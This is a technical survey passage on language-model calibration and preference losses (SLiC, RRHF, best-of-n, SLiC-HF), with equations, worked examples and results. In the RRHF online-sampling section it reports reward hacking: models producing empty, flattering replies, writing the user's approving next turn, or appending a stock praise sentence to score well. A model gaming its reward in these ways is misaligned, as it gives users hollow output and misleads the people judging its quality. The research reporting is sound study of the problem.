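$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reward}}=-\sum_i \mathrm{sim}(y_i)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\sum_j\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)}$$

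The rank loss is a hinge loss on a random pair of candidates, and it uses only which one is better. The margin loss also uses a random pair, but its margin is proportional to the pair's difference in similarity. The list rank loss uses the positions of all candidates in the ranking. It is BRIO's loss without length normalisation of the log-probabilities. The expected reward loss is the minimum-risk loss from machine translation with similarity in place of cost. It uses the similarity values of the whole list and needs no margin. The two pairwise losses take less memory because each term involves only two candidates.

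For the four candidates A to D, let the quality labels stand in for similarity and set δ to 1. The first three losses are then:

| Pair, better candidate first | Current lead in log-probability | Rank loss | Margin loss | List rank loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, D | −2 | 3 | 2.8 | 5 |
| B, C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, D | −3 | 4 | 3.5 | 5 |
| C, D | −5 | 6 | 5.4 | 6 |

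The rank loss is 0 for A against B, because A leads by exactly the margin. For A against D it is 3, because the short candidate D leads by 2 and the loss adds the margin of 1. Every pair with a positive loss contains D. The expected reward loss also acts mainly on D, which has 84% of the probability in the list. The probability-weighted average similarity is only 0.21, and the loss falls as probability moves from D to the others, mostly to A.

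DPO's loss for A and D is only 0.31, because A's reference-normalised score is 1 higher than D's. The rank loss stays positive until A is more probable than D by the full margin. A decoder that searches for probable outputs will choose A over D only if A is more probable.

The rank and margin losses differ most on near ties. Zhao and colleagues used a margin of δ = 10 in their final models, so the rank loss requires B to lead C by 10, even though their labels are 0.6 and 0.5. B's current lead of 2 therefore gives a loss of 8. The margin loss requires a lead of only 1, which B already has.

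### Two regularisers

The first regulariser is the usual cross-entropy on the reference output, as in BRIO. The second penalises the KL divergence between the calibrated model and the fine-tuned model π_ft at each position of the reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}}=-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(\bar y_t\mid x,\bar y_{<t}),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{kl}}=\sum_t\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,\bar y_{<t})\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,\bar y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ft}}(v\mid x,\bar y_{<t})}$$

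The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The formula printed in the paper includes only the term for the reference token ȳ_t. That term alone would be lowest when the token's probability had fallen to about 37% of its original value, so Zhao and colleagues almost certainly meant the sum over the vocabulary. Cross-entropy pulls the model towards the reference text, while the KL term keeps it near the distribution it had after fine-tuning.

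### The ablation

Zhao and colleagues compared these choices on a PEGASUS model with about 500 million parameters and four summarisation datasets. The datasets were CNN/DailyMail, XSum, RedditTIFU-long (informal Reddit stories with their authors' summaries) and SAMSum (chat dialogues with summaries by linguists). Their overall score combines three ROUGE variants and averages them over the datasets. Gains are relative to the fine-tuned model.

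| What varied | Option | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss | Rank | 4.27% |
| | Margin | 3.63% |
| | List rank | 3.49% |
| | Expected reward | 3.47% |
| Regulariser | KL divergence | 4.09% |
| | Cross-entropy | 4.06% |
| | None | 3.48% |
| Similarity function | ROUGE | 3.26% |
| | Decoder states | 3.20% |
| | Token embeddings, which ignore context | 1.64% |
| Source of candidates | Beam search | 3.70% |
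| | Nucleus sampling | 3.51% |
| | Diverse beam search | 3.26% |
| Starting checkpoint | Lowest perplexity | 4.93% |
| | Highest ROUGE | 3.96% |

Every version of SLiC beat fine-tuning, and about 85% of the gain remained without a regulariser. Scoring candidates with the model's own decoder states worked about as well as scoring them with ROUGE, even though ROUGE was also the evaluation metric. The choice of starting checkpoint made more difference than the choice of loss. The better checkpoint was the one with the lowest perplexity, meaning that it predicted the reference text best, rather than the one with the highest ROUGE.

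Zhao and colleagues recommended the simplest combination: a checkpoint chosen by perplexity, candidates from beam search, the rank loss and the KL regulariser.

### Whether order matters more than magnitude

Because the rank loss came first, Zhao and colleagues inferred that the relative order of candidates matters more than the absolute value of their similarity. The evidence is thin. The rank loss beat the margin loss by 0.64 percentage points, which is about 0.2 points on the combined ROUGE score. It led on three datasets and trailed on RedditTIFU-long.

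One recipe, which combines the expected reward loss, cross-entropy and the ROUGE-selected checkpoint, appears in four of the ablation's comparisons, with gains of 3.20%, 3.47%, 3.70% and 3.96%. Shared settings such as the learning rate differed between comparisons. The 0.76-point spread in this recipe's gains is wider than the gap between the rank and margin losses. The loss comparison used the best learning rate and margin for each loss, which makes it fairer, but the table gives a single figure per loss and no error bars.

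The advantage may instead have come from training on random pairs, since the two pairwise losses came first and second, ahead of the two listwise losses. The list rank loss uses only order, like the rank loss, but it scored slightly below the margin loss, which uses magnitudes.

Even when a loss ignores the size of quality gaps between candidates, those gaps may affect the results through the choice of training data. In *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) calibrated a long-document summariser with BRIO's loss on clinical, chemical and biomedical texts. For each text they picked 4 of 20 candidates by various rules. Sets with the largest quality gaps improved relevance by 0.110 standard deviations over fine-tuning, as did random sets, while sets with the smallest gaps improved it by 0.067. Near ties therefore seem to make worse training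 data, but choosing the largest gaps was no better than choosing at random. Adams and colleagues claim only a trend, because their selection rules changed several properties of the sets at once.

Reward-model training has a similar history. According to Lambert, Meta used the strength of each preference as a margin in the reward model's loss for Llama 2, but dropped the margin for Llama 3 after the improvement shrank with scale. Most developers use only which response won.

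The best result for magnitudes on this kind of task comes from translation. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, minimised the negative Pearson correlation between log-probability and quality over a list of k candidates:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pearson}}=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{z_i-\mu_z}{\sigma_z}\cdot\frac{q_i-\mu_q}{\sigma_q}$$

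Here z_i is the log-probability of candidate i, q_i is its quality score, and μ and σ are means and standard deviations over the list. For candidates A to D the correlation is −0.41, so the loss is 0.41, again mainly because of D. Like BRIO's loss, this loss needs an added likelihood term, which Wu and colleagues applied to the best candidate.

The Pearson loss outperformed CPO, a pairwise preference method for translation, on a model with 13 billion parameters. Their average scores over nine target languages were 89.3 and 87.1 on XCOMET, a learned metric. But CPO trained only on the best and worst of 16 candidates, while the Pearson loss used all of them. The result shows that a list with quality values can beat a single pair, but it doesn't separate the effect of the values from that of the extra candidates. LiPO and its successors, from 2024 on, tested label values more directly.

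### Beam size, length and repetition

As in the BRIO experiments, Zhao and colleagues varied the beam width before and after calibration. ROUGE-1 for the 500M model on two of the datasets was:

| Beam width | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, fine-tuned | 45.11 | 44.54 | 44.78 | 44.58 | 44.33 |
| CNN/DailyMail, calibrated | 45.72 | 46.46 | 46.72 | 46.81 | 46.90 |
| RedditTIFU-long, fine-tuned | 27.78 | 27.75 | 26.88 | 25.51 | 24.10 |
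| RedditTIFU-long, calibrated | 30.00 | 30.24 | 30.25 | 30.31 | 30.02 |

The improvement is monotonic, as the paper describes it, on CNN/DailyMail but not on RedditTIFU-long, where the score slipped at a width of 20. Calibration's larger effect was to stop wide beams from seriously lowering scores. On RedditTIFU-long, the fine-tuned model lost 3.7 points between widths 1 and 20, while the calibrated model lost nothing. Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in translation. After calibration, beam search with a width of 5 matched the quality of sampling 100 translations and choosing the best with a separate model.

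Calibration also made length normalisation unnecessary. Without length normalisation, the fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail fell from 44.74 to 39.37, and its overall score dropped by 5.15%. The calibrated model's overall gain was 3.42% with length normalisation and 3.31% without. In the four-candidate example, a loss on raw log-probabilities lowers D's log-probability directly, so decoding needs no correction for D's length. This works only to the extent that the training candidates include short, poor outputs like D.

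Calibration also reduced repetition. On RedditTIFU-long, 0.90% of the fine-tuned model's summaries contained a phrase repeated back to back, compared with 0.09% of the human references and 0.03% of the calibrated model's summaries without length normalisation. The fine-tuned rates on the other three datasets were already 0.2% or lower, so most of the evidence for this reduction comes from Reddit.

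### Model size and final scores

Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment on models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters and found no clear sign of diminishing returns. The gains in ROUGE-1 at a beam width of 5 were:

| Dataset | 50M | 200M | 500M | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 2.20 | 2.10 | 1.77 | 1.68 |
| XSum | 1.01 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| RedditTIFU-long | 3.08 | 1.90 | 2.98 | 2.79 |
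| SAMSum | 1.01 | 1.31 | 0.67 | 1.48 |

Only CNN/DailyMail shows a steady decline. On that dataset, a calibrated 200M-parameter model scored 46.18, higher than the fine-tuned 2B model at any beam width. Model size mattered more on XSum, where even the calibrated 500M model scored below the fine-tuned 2B model's best.

The final results are for the 2B model, calibrated on eight tasks, including question generation and turning structured data into text. The beam width was 5 for the fine-tuned model and 10 for the calibrated one.

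| Dataset and metric | Fine-tuned | Calibrated | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 | 44.31 | 47.97 | 47.78 (BRIO) |
| RedditTIFU-long, ROUGE-1 | 28.73 | 32.03 | 30.31 |
| XSum, ROUGE-2 | 26.77 | 27.09 | 27.1 (268B parameters) |
| SAMSum, ROUGE-2 | 29.21 | 29.88 | 29.60 (20B parameters) |
| WebNLG, data to text, ROUGE-2 | 52.97 | 55.52 | 55.40 (20B parameters) |

The calibrated model matched or beat much larger models on several tasks. On CNN/DailyMail, however, it beat the previous best model, a BRIO model about a sixth of its size, by 0.19 points. The gain on XSum was small. All these scores measure overlap with a reference text, so they can't show whether calibration also taught the models to reproduce errors in the references, as happened with BRIO.

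### Fixed candidates

SLiC's candidates come from the model as it was before calibration. As training proceeds, they become less like the outputs the model would now produce. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Momentum Calibration for Text Generation*, tried to correct this two months later with a method called MoCa. A second copy of the model generates the candidates, and its weights ξ slowly follow those of the model in training, θ:

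$$\xi\leftarrow m\,\xi+(1-m)\,\theta,\qquad m\approx0.99$$

MoCa, using a BRIO-style loss and a 400M-parameter BART model, scored 48.88 in ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 47.97 for SLiC's 2B model. MoCa also scored higher on SAMSum (55.13 to 54.37), but SLiC still scored higher on XSum.

The refreshed candidates account for only part of this gain. In a direct comparison on CNN/DailyMail, they raised ROUGE-1 from 48.31 to 48.88. On SAMSum, they raised it from 53.74 to 54.10. The rest of MoCa's gain on SAMSum came from giving later tokens more weight in the score. Copying the training model into the generator after every update scored no better than using fixed candidates, perhaps because the candidates then changed too quickly.

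SLiC also needs a good reference output for every training input, a limitation that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Summarisation datasets include these references, but open-ended requests to an assistant usually don't come with one. In 2023, SLiC-HF replaced the similarity score with human preferences.

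## RRHF: ranking responses by a reward model's scores, April 2023

*RRHF* (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback; Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) was designed as a simpler replacement for PPO. It keeps most of BRIO, including the ranking loss over every pair of candidates and the added cross-entropy term, but it orders the candidates by a reward model's scores instead of ROUGE scores, so ranking needs no reference output.

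### The loss

The candidates for a prompt can come from the model itself, from other models or from people. The reward model gives each candidate a reward r, and the language model gives it a score p, its log-probability per token. The loss is

$$p_i=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{|y_i|},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}}=\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\ p_i-p_j)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ft}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{best}}\mid x),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ft}}$$

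where y_best is the candidate with the highest reward. The ranking term is a hinge loss with a margin of zero. A pair adds to it only if the worse response has the higher score. Yuan and colleagues dropped BRIO's margin because they got good results without it and tuning it took time. They also weighted the two terms equally, after finding that weights of 10 and 100 on the ranking loss made results worse.

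Candidates A, B, C and D have scores of −1.9, −1.3, −2.05 and −3.6. Only A and B are in the wrong order, and B leads by 0.6, so the ranking loss is 0.6. BRIO's loss was 0.75 because its margin also penalised A's narrow lead over C. Training on RRHF's ranking loss raises A's score and lowers B's until they are equal and the loss is zero. The loss would also be zero if all four candidates had the same score, so the cross-entropy term has to put A ahead.

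The ranking loss does not penalize D, which already has the lowest score per token. Only the cross-entropy term counteracts D's high total probability, by making A more probable.

In the formula as printed, the cross-entropy is a sum over tokens, while the scores in the ranking loss are averages. For A, the cross-entropy is 38, and its gradient on each of A's 20 tokens is 20 times as large as the ranking loss's. So RRHF in this form is mostly supervised fine-tuning on the best candidate, with a small correction for order. If the code averaged the cross-entropy over tokens instead, the two terms would have equally large gradients on A's tokens.

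### Training without a value model or a reference model

RRHF compares the candidate responses for a prompt with one another, so it doesn't need a baseline from PPO's critic (value model). The reward model can score all the candidates before training starts, so it doesn't have to stay in memory during training.

Yuan and colleagues had a different reason for dropping the reference model. RRHF samples responses before training, when the model and the reference model are still identical, so PPO's KL penalty would be zero for every sample. Training therefore needs only one model in memory. Generating the candidates and training each took four to six hours with 7-billion-parameter models on eight GPUs.

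However, the model moves away from its starting point during training, and RRHF's loss, unlike DPO's, doesn't measure how far. Only the cross-entropy term limits this movement.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*, found a case where RRHF's ranking loss made a model better at ranking solutions but less accurate at producing them. They trained a 7B LLaMA model on 1,000 school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset, each with eight solutions rated by ChatGPT. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a test accuracy of 20.8%. Adding the ranking loss cut accuracy to 7.5%, although the model scored correct solutions above incorrect ones in 87% of comparisons, up from 69%.

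Wang and colleagues blamed the ranking loss for pushing down worse responses with the same strength however small the ordering error. Most of these responses were reasonable text from a capable model, so lowering their probability damaged the model's general ability to write solutions. When they blocked the gradient through the worse response, so that training could only raise the better one, accuracy rose to 25.5%. Cutting the ranking loss to a tenth of its weight raised accuracy only to 18.8%, still below ordinary fine-tuning.

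### Results on the Helpful and Harmless data

Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains dialogues with a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt. They started mainly from Alpaca, a 7B LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. For each prompt they generated four candidates and added the two from the dataset, giving six responses and therefore 15 pairs.

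The reward model was trained on the same dataset and matched the human choice on 68% of test pairs. It both ranked the training candidates and scored the results, so the figures below are proxy rewards, where higher is better.

| Responses | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Dataset, rejected | −1.48 |
| Dataset, preferred | −1.24 |
| Alpaca before preference training | −1.18 |
| Alpaca with PPO | −1.03 |
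| Alpaca with RRHF, candidates from diverse beam search | −1.03 |
| Alpaca, best of 4 samples | −0.97 |
| Alpaca with RRHF, candidates from top-p sampling | −0.96 |

With diverse beam search, RRHF tied with PPO, averaging three runs that ranged from −1.05 to −1.01. The gain from top-p sampling is therefore larger than the variation between runs. RRHF's advantage was greater when training started from plain LLaMA, where it scored −1.34 against −1.62 for PPO. But the text became much less natural. Its perplexity under GPT-2, a separate language model, was 67 after RRHF, 43 after PPO and 21 before either. The PPO baseline may also have been weak, since Yuan and colleagues took its settings from an existing configuration for a different model.

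They then asked people to compare 100 pairs of responses for each of three opponents:

| Opponent of RRHF with diverse beam search | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred responses in the dataset | 59 | 30 | 11 |
| PPO | 27 | 48 | 25 |
| RRHF after a second round of training | 0 | 90 | 10 |

RRHF and PPO were about even in this test, although Yuan and colleagues write that RRHF outperformed PPO. RRHF won 27 of the 52 comparisons that had a winner, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about nine times in ten. Pairs of annotators agreed only 57.7% of the time. RRHF clearly beat the dataset's responses, but Alpaca already had a higher average reward than those responses before any preference training. The reason to prefer RRHF over PPO is therefore that it needs fewer resources.

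RRHF also made the model better at ranking responses. The trained model gave the dataset's preferred response a higher log-probability per token than the rejected one 61.75% of the time, compared with 45.13% for Alpaca and 46.03% after PPO.

### The best-of-n reading

The quality of the candidates largely determined the result. Yuan and colleagues varied them and recorded, for each set, the average reward of all candidates and of the best candidate per prompt. All of these runs started from Alpaca:

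| Candidates | All candidates | Best candidate | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's two responses | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Four from diverse beam search | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Four from beam search, plus the dataset's two | −1.31 | −1.00 | −1.03 |
| Four from diverse beam search, plus the dataset's two | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| The same, second round | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
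| The same, third round | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

Training on the dataset's responses alone lowered Alpaca's reward from its starting value of −1.18. LLaMA and a version of Alpaca already fine-tuned on the dataset both ended at −1.31, though they had started at −1.89 and −1.46. Later work put more effort into the candidate responses. RSO, for example, samples them from an estimate of the optimal policy.

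In the first round, the trained model's reward is close to that of the best candidate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big]\approx\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i R(x,y_i)\Big]$$

The printed formula has the maximum outside the average, which would give the average reward of the best single source of candidates, but the measurements are averages of the best reward for each prompt. In ten first-round runs with three starting models, the trained model's reward was between 0.08 below and 0.01 above this average. Yuan and colleagues concluded that RRHF learns to imitate best-of-n sampling. An RRHF model generates one response each time someone uses it, instead of the n responses that best-of-n sampling requires.

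The trained model matched the best candidate less closely in later rounds, falling short by 0.19 in the second and 0.29 in the third. Part of this gap may come from the measurement, because Yuan and colleagues cut off the test responses at the end of the first turn but did not cut off the training candidates.

Best-of-n changes the model's distribution in a known way. *BOND* (2024) derives its exact form, which simplifies if the model rarely generates the same response twice:

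$$\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}(y\mid x)\approx n\,F(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here F(y) is the chance that a new sample has a lower reward than y. With n = 4, a response with a higher reward than 90% of samples becomes 2.9 times as likely, and a median response becomes half as likely. For any reward model, the KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 2.50 for n = 32. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) therefore treats n as a coarse control on the distance from the original model.

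If RRHF approximates best-of-n, its target is a limited distance from the starting model, which helps explain how a single round can manage without a KL penalty. Each further round starts from the previous round's model, so the total distance can keep growing.

Imitating best-of-n is also a reasonable aim. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) show that the best-of-n distribution is essentially what RLHF would produce under a particular transformation of the reward, and that it gives the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) trained a model to match this distribution directly. On summarisation and controlled generation, it outperformed models trained on the standard RLHF objective.

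### What the ranking loss adds

A simpler way to imitate best-of-n is to fine-tune on the best candidate without the ranking loss. When Yuan and colleagues tried this with beam-search candidates, the reward was −1.14, compared with −1.03 with the ranking loss. Alpaca had started at −1.18, so imitation alone gained 0.04 and the ranking loss added another 0.11, which was most of the improvement in this experiment.

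*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month, got much more out of imitation by repeating it, and matched or beat PPO without a ranking loss. It sampled up to 32 responses per prompt, fine-tuned on the one with the highest reward, and repeated this with the improved model for about 10 to 18 rounds. On the Helpful and Harmless data, this raised the reward of a fine-tuned 7B LLaMA model from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 2.08 for PPO. These scores can't be compared with RRHF's because the reward models were different. Human raters preferred RAFT to that PPO model by 66 to 14 with 20 ties, and to a PPO model with a weaker KL penalty by 44 to 32 with 24 ties.

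In the most direct test, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026, *Learning from Saturated Data*) trained a 1.7B Qwen3 model on long sums that it usually got wrong, using the model's own judgements to rank its answers. They modified RRHF's ranking loss to give more weight to pairs with a larger quality gap, but removing this change made almost no difference. Compared with fine-tuning on the best response alone, adding the ranking loss raised accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points, with the loss weighted at 0.01, and the share of questions solved in at least one of eight attempts by at most 1.5 points, at a weight of 0.1. Weights of 0.5 and above, including RRHF's standard weight of 1, lowered both.

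The cross-entropy term, however, was essential. Without it, accuracy fell from 39.8% to 6.7%, below the untrained model's 10.6%. BRIO's generator had similarly collapsed when trained on its ranking loss alone. Hiss and colleagues conclude that in this setting RRHF works mainly by imitating the best response. They add that the model ranked its own answers poorly, so the ranking loss might help more with a better ranker.

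Wang and colleagues' GSM8K results are consistent with this. Even when they blocked the gradient through worse responses, RRHF scored 25.5%, hardly better than the 25.1% from fine-tuning on selected good solutions. On mathematics, then, RRHF is little more than best-of-n distillation, and the ranking loss can do harm at full weight. The clearest evidence that the ranking loss adds something comes from Yuan and colleagues' dialogue experiment, where the same reward model supplied the rankings and measured the gain.

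The results for their assistant model, Wombat, provide weaker support. Alibaba DAMO Academy (2023) released it on 13 April 2023. Yuan and colleagues built it from Alpaca with five responses to each of about 46,000 prompts, two from ChatGPT and one each from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, LLaMA and Alpaca. ChatGPT, in place of a reward model, scored all five for relevance, correctness, coherence and safety. On 80 test questions, Wombat scored 612 points, compared with 574 for an Alpaca model trained only to imitate ChatGPT's responses. Wombat lost to ChatGPT by 548 to 669. Its lead over Alpaca can't be attributed to the ranking loss alone, because Wombat also had an extra stage of training and was trained on responses from more models.

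### Online sampling and reward hacking

Yuan and colleagues also tried generating candidates during training, as PPO does, and updated the sampling model every 32 steps. The average reward rose to 0.34, more than a point above any other run on this data, but perplexity rose from about 14 to 64. The model had learned to answer with friendly, empty text such as "That sounds great! I appreciate your help," followed by more thanks and offers of help.

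This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model. Fixed candidates limit it because the training data contain only responses from the original model or the dataset. With online sampling, a stock reply that scores well becomes more probable and appears more often among the next candidates. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) describes a similar danger in best-of-n, which, when n is large, selects responses that score well under an imperfect reward model but are actually worse.

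The models trained online also tended to continue past their own reply and write the user's next message, confirming that the reply was harmless and helpful. Yuan and colleagues cut this text off before scoring, so it does not account for the 0.34.

They repaired the online run by bringing back PPO's penalty and ranking candidates by

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad \beta=0.01$$

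If a stock reply had a log-probability of −100 under the reference model and −5 under the model in training, the penalty would be 0.95. That is more than the standard deviation of the candidates' rewards, about 0.66, so the reply would usually drop in the ranking. With the penalty, perplexity fell to 20 and the reward was −0.86, the best of any run that still produced sensible text. But the penalty required a reference model and another coefficient to tune, which RRHF was meant to avoid, and online training took about 30 hours instead of four to six.

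A fluency check does not always catch reward hacking. In a second experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. Online RRHF without the penalty raised the reward from 0.54 to 0.99. Perplexity fell from 35 to 32, which would normally suggest better text, but the model was ending unrelated reviews with the same sentence, "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone." With a penalty of 0.1, the reward was 0.64, close to PPO's 0.63 under the same penalty.

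## SLiC-HF: calibration on human preferences, May 2023

SLiC scored candidates by their similarity to a reference output, so no candidate could score higher than the reference. In summarisation that limit is low, because many reference summaries come from web pages, and several studies had found that people preferred the summaries of RLHF models to the references. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) removed the limit by replacing similarity with human preference (HF stands for human feedback). Five of its six authors had also written the SLiC paper.

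Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had collected the data at OpenAI to train a summariser with PPO, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The dataset, TL;DR, contains about 123,000 Reddit posts, each with a summary by the post's author, and 64,832 comparisons in which a labeller chose the better of two summaries. Most of the compared summaries came from models.

### The loss

SLiC-HF keeps SLiC's rank loss and adds cross-entropy:

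$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\ \delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{ref}}\mid x)$$

Here y_w is the preferred summary, y_l the rejected one and y_ref a target summary. The first term is a hinge loss on raw sequence log-probabilities, with the margin δ set to 1. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the model close to its starting point. SLiC's KL regulariser had worked about as well, but it needs a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model.

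For candidates A through D, the hinge term has the same values as SLiC's rank loss. For example, it is 3 when a judge prefers A over D.

Later sources often use the name SLiC-HF for a different loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as a hinge loss on reference-normalised scores. TRL, a popular training library, offers that loss as an option in its DPO trainer. The 2023 loss does not use a reference model.

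### Direct and sample-rank

Zhao and colleagues tried two sources of training pairs. The direct recipe uses the human comparisons unchanged, so it needs no sampling or ranking model and takes about as much engineering as ordinary fine-tuning. Its weakness is that the summaries came from other models and may differ greatly from what the model being trained would produce.

In the sample-rank recipe, the fine-tuned model generates candidates, eight per post in most experiments, and a second model ranks them. The human comparisons are used only to train the ranking model.

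The target y_ref can be the dataset's reference summary or the top-ranked candidate. These gave similar win rates of 86.21% and 85.51%, respectively, as measured by the ranking model, so the method also works for prompts without a reference output, which the original SLiC could not handle.

### Ranking by tournament

Zhao and colleagues compared two kinds of model for judging summaries, both built on T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter text-to-text model. The pointwise reward model takes a post and one summary and outputs "Good" or "Bad", and the probability of "Good" is the summary's score. The pairwise ranking model takes a post and two summaries and outputs "A" or "B".

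On held-out human comparisons, the ranking model agreed with the labeller 73.23% of the time and the reward model 71.34%. Training the reward model pointwise adds noise because the loser of each pair is labelled "Bad" even if both summaries were good. Both models may have had little room to improve, since Stiennon and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

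A pairwise ranking model gives no scores to sort by, so SLiC-HF runs a knockout tournament. The model compares candidates two at a time, and the winners advance until one remains. Each comparison eliminates one candidate and yields one training pair, so m candidates give m − 1 pairs. Eight candidates give 7 of the 28 possible pairs.

The draw affects the loss. Suppose the ranking model orders candidates A to D correctly. Three draws are possible:

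| First round | Final | Pair with a positive loss | Total hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, C–D | A–C | C over D | 6 |
| A–C, B–D | A–B | B over D | 4 |
| A–D, B–C | A–B | A over D | 3 |

D loses its first match in every draw, so it appears in exactly one pair. The overall winner appears in every round, always as the better response. A tournament therefore gives more weight to the best candidates than choosing pairs at random would.

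This extra weight has brought mixed gains. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested it with DPO's logistic loss in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers. With eight candidates, running the whole tournament instead of only the first round raised the win rate from 88.63% to 90.69% according to the ranking model, but only from 68.51% to 68.57% according to an outside judge, Google's PaLM 2-L. With 64 candidates, the win rate according to PaLM 2-L rose from 68.84% to 71.08%.

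### Results on Reddit TL;DR

The main experiments used T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters. The win rate is the share of its summaries that the ranking model preferred to the human reference:

| Training | Words per summary | ROUGE-1 | Ranker win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 23.57 | 35.10 | 44.96% |
| More SFT, on summaries people preferred | 31.22 | 33.02 | 51.65% |
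| More SFT, on the best of 8 samples | 28.26 | 35.39 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.03 | 33.76 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-rank with reward model | 38.44 | 33.87 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-rank with ranking model | 37.96 | 34.49 | 86.21% |

Further fine-tuning on the best of eight samples is best-of-n distillation, which accounts for most of RRHF's success on mathematics. In SLiC-HF, the ranking loss added another 21 points, a much larger contribution than it made in RRHF's mathematics results. However, the summaries also became about ten words longer, and the same model ordered the training pairs and measured the gain.

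The same caution applies to the ranking model's 3.8-point advantage over the reward model in the last two rows, because the ranking model was also the judge. ROUGE fell slightly, as Zhao and colleagues expected, because training no longer rewarded similarity to the reference.

### Why the direct recipe kept lengthening summaries

With the direct recipe, the calibration loss fell normally, but the summaries kept getting longer and their length never stabilized. Sample-rank converged reliably. Zhao and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar text in the human comparisons caused the growth in length.

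The lengths in the dataset fit this explanation. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) measured them in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* while reproducing OpenAI's work with open models. The reference summaries used for fine-tuning had at most 53 tokens, while summaries in the comparisons had up to 169. The median preferred summary had 32 tokens and the median rejected one had 30.

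A two-token difference is small, but a hinge loss on raw log-probabilities probably amplifies it, because longer texts usually have lower log-probabilities. When people prefer the shorter summary, its log-probability often already exceeds the longer one's by the margin, so the pair contributes no gradient. When they prefer the longer summary, its log-probability is usually lower, so training raises it and lowers that of the shorter summary. Most of the gradient therefore comes from pairs in which people preferred the longer summary.

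Sample-rank has the same bias, and its summaries grew from 24 to 38 words. But its candidates have only the lengths that the fine-tuned model produces, which limits this growth.

The direct recipe's 82.92% comes from the checkpoint that the ranking model rated best, before the summaries had grown too long, so even this recipe used a ranking model to decide when to stop.

When Liu and colleagues retested the direct recipe without the cross-entropy term, it won 86.92% of comparisons according to the ranking model but only 60.54% according to PaLM 2-L. DPO, trained on the same pairs, scored 84.35% and 67.72%. Liu and colleagues interpreted the gap as reward hacking. The direct recipe never trains on the ranking model's scores, so any hacking must have come from choosing the checkpoint or from biases in the human comparisons, such as a preference for longer outputs, that both the trained model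 and the ranking model learned.

The direct recipe did much worse on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. The ranking model scored its responses above the dataset's preferred ones in only 35.95% of comparisons, versus 80.82% for sample-rank.

Training on newer samples helps further. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the reference-normalised version of the loss and sampled new pairs from the model throughout training, with PaLM 2-L choosing the better response. On TL;DR, human raters preferred this model 71.43% of the time and a model trained on the fixed human comparisons 1.59% of the time, with the rest tied.

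### Human evaluation

Zhao and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose the best of four summaries for each of 100 posts, with three raters per post. Raters chose SLiC-HF's summary 73% of the time, the human reference 13%, and the SFT model and a version given more SFT on the best samples 5% each. SLiC-HF's summaries averaged 3.82 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.32 for the version with more SFT. SLiC-HF also led when the researchers compared summaries of similar length. Raters marked 96.56% of its summaries as factual and 94.85% of the SFT model's, a difference of only about five ratings.

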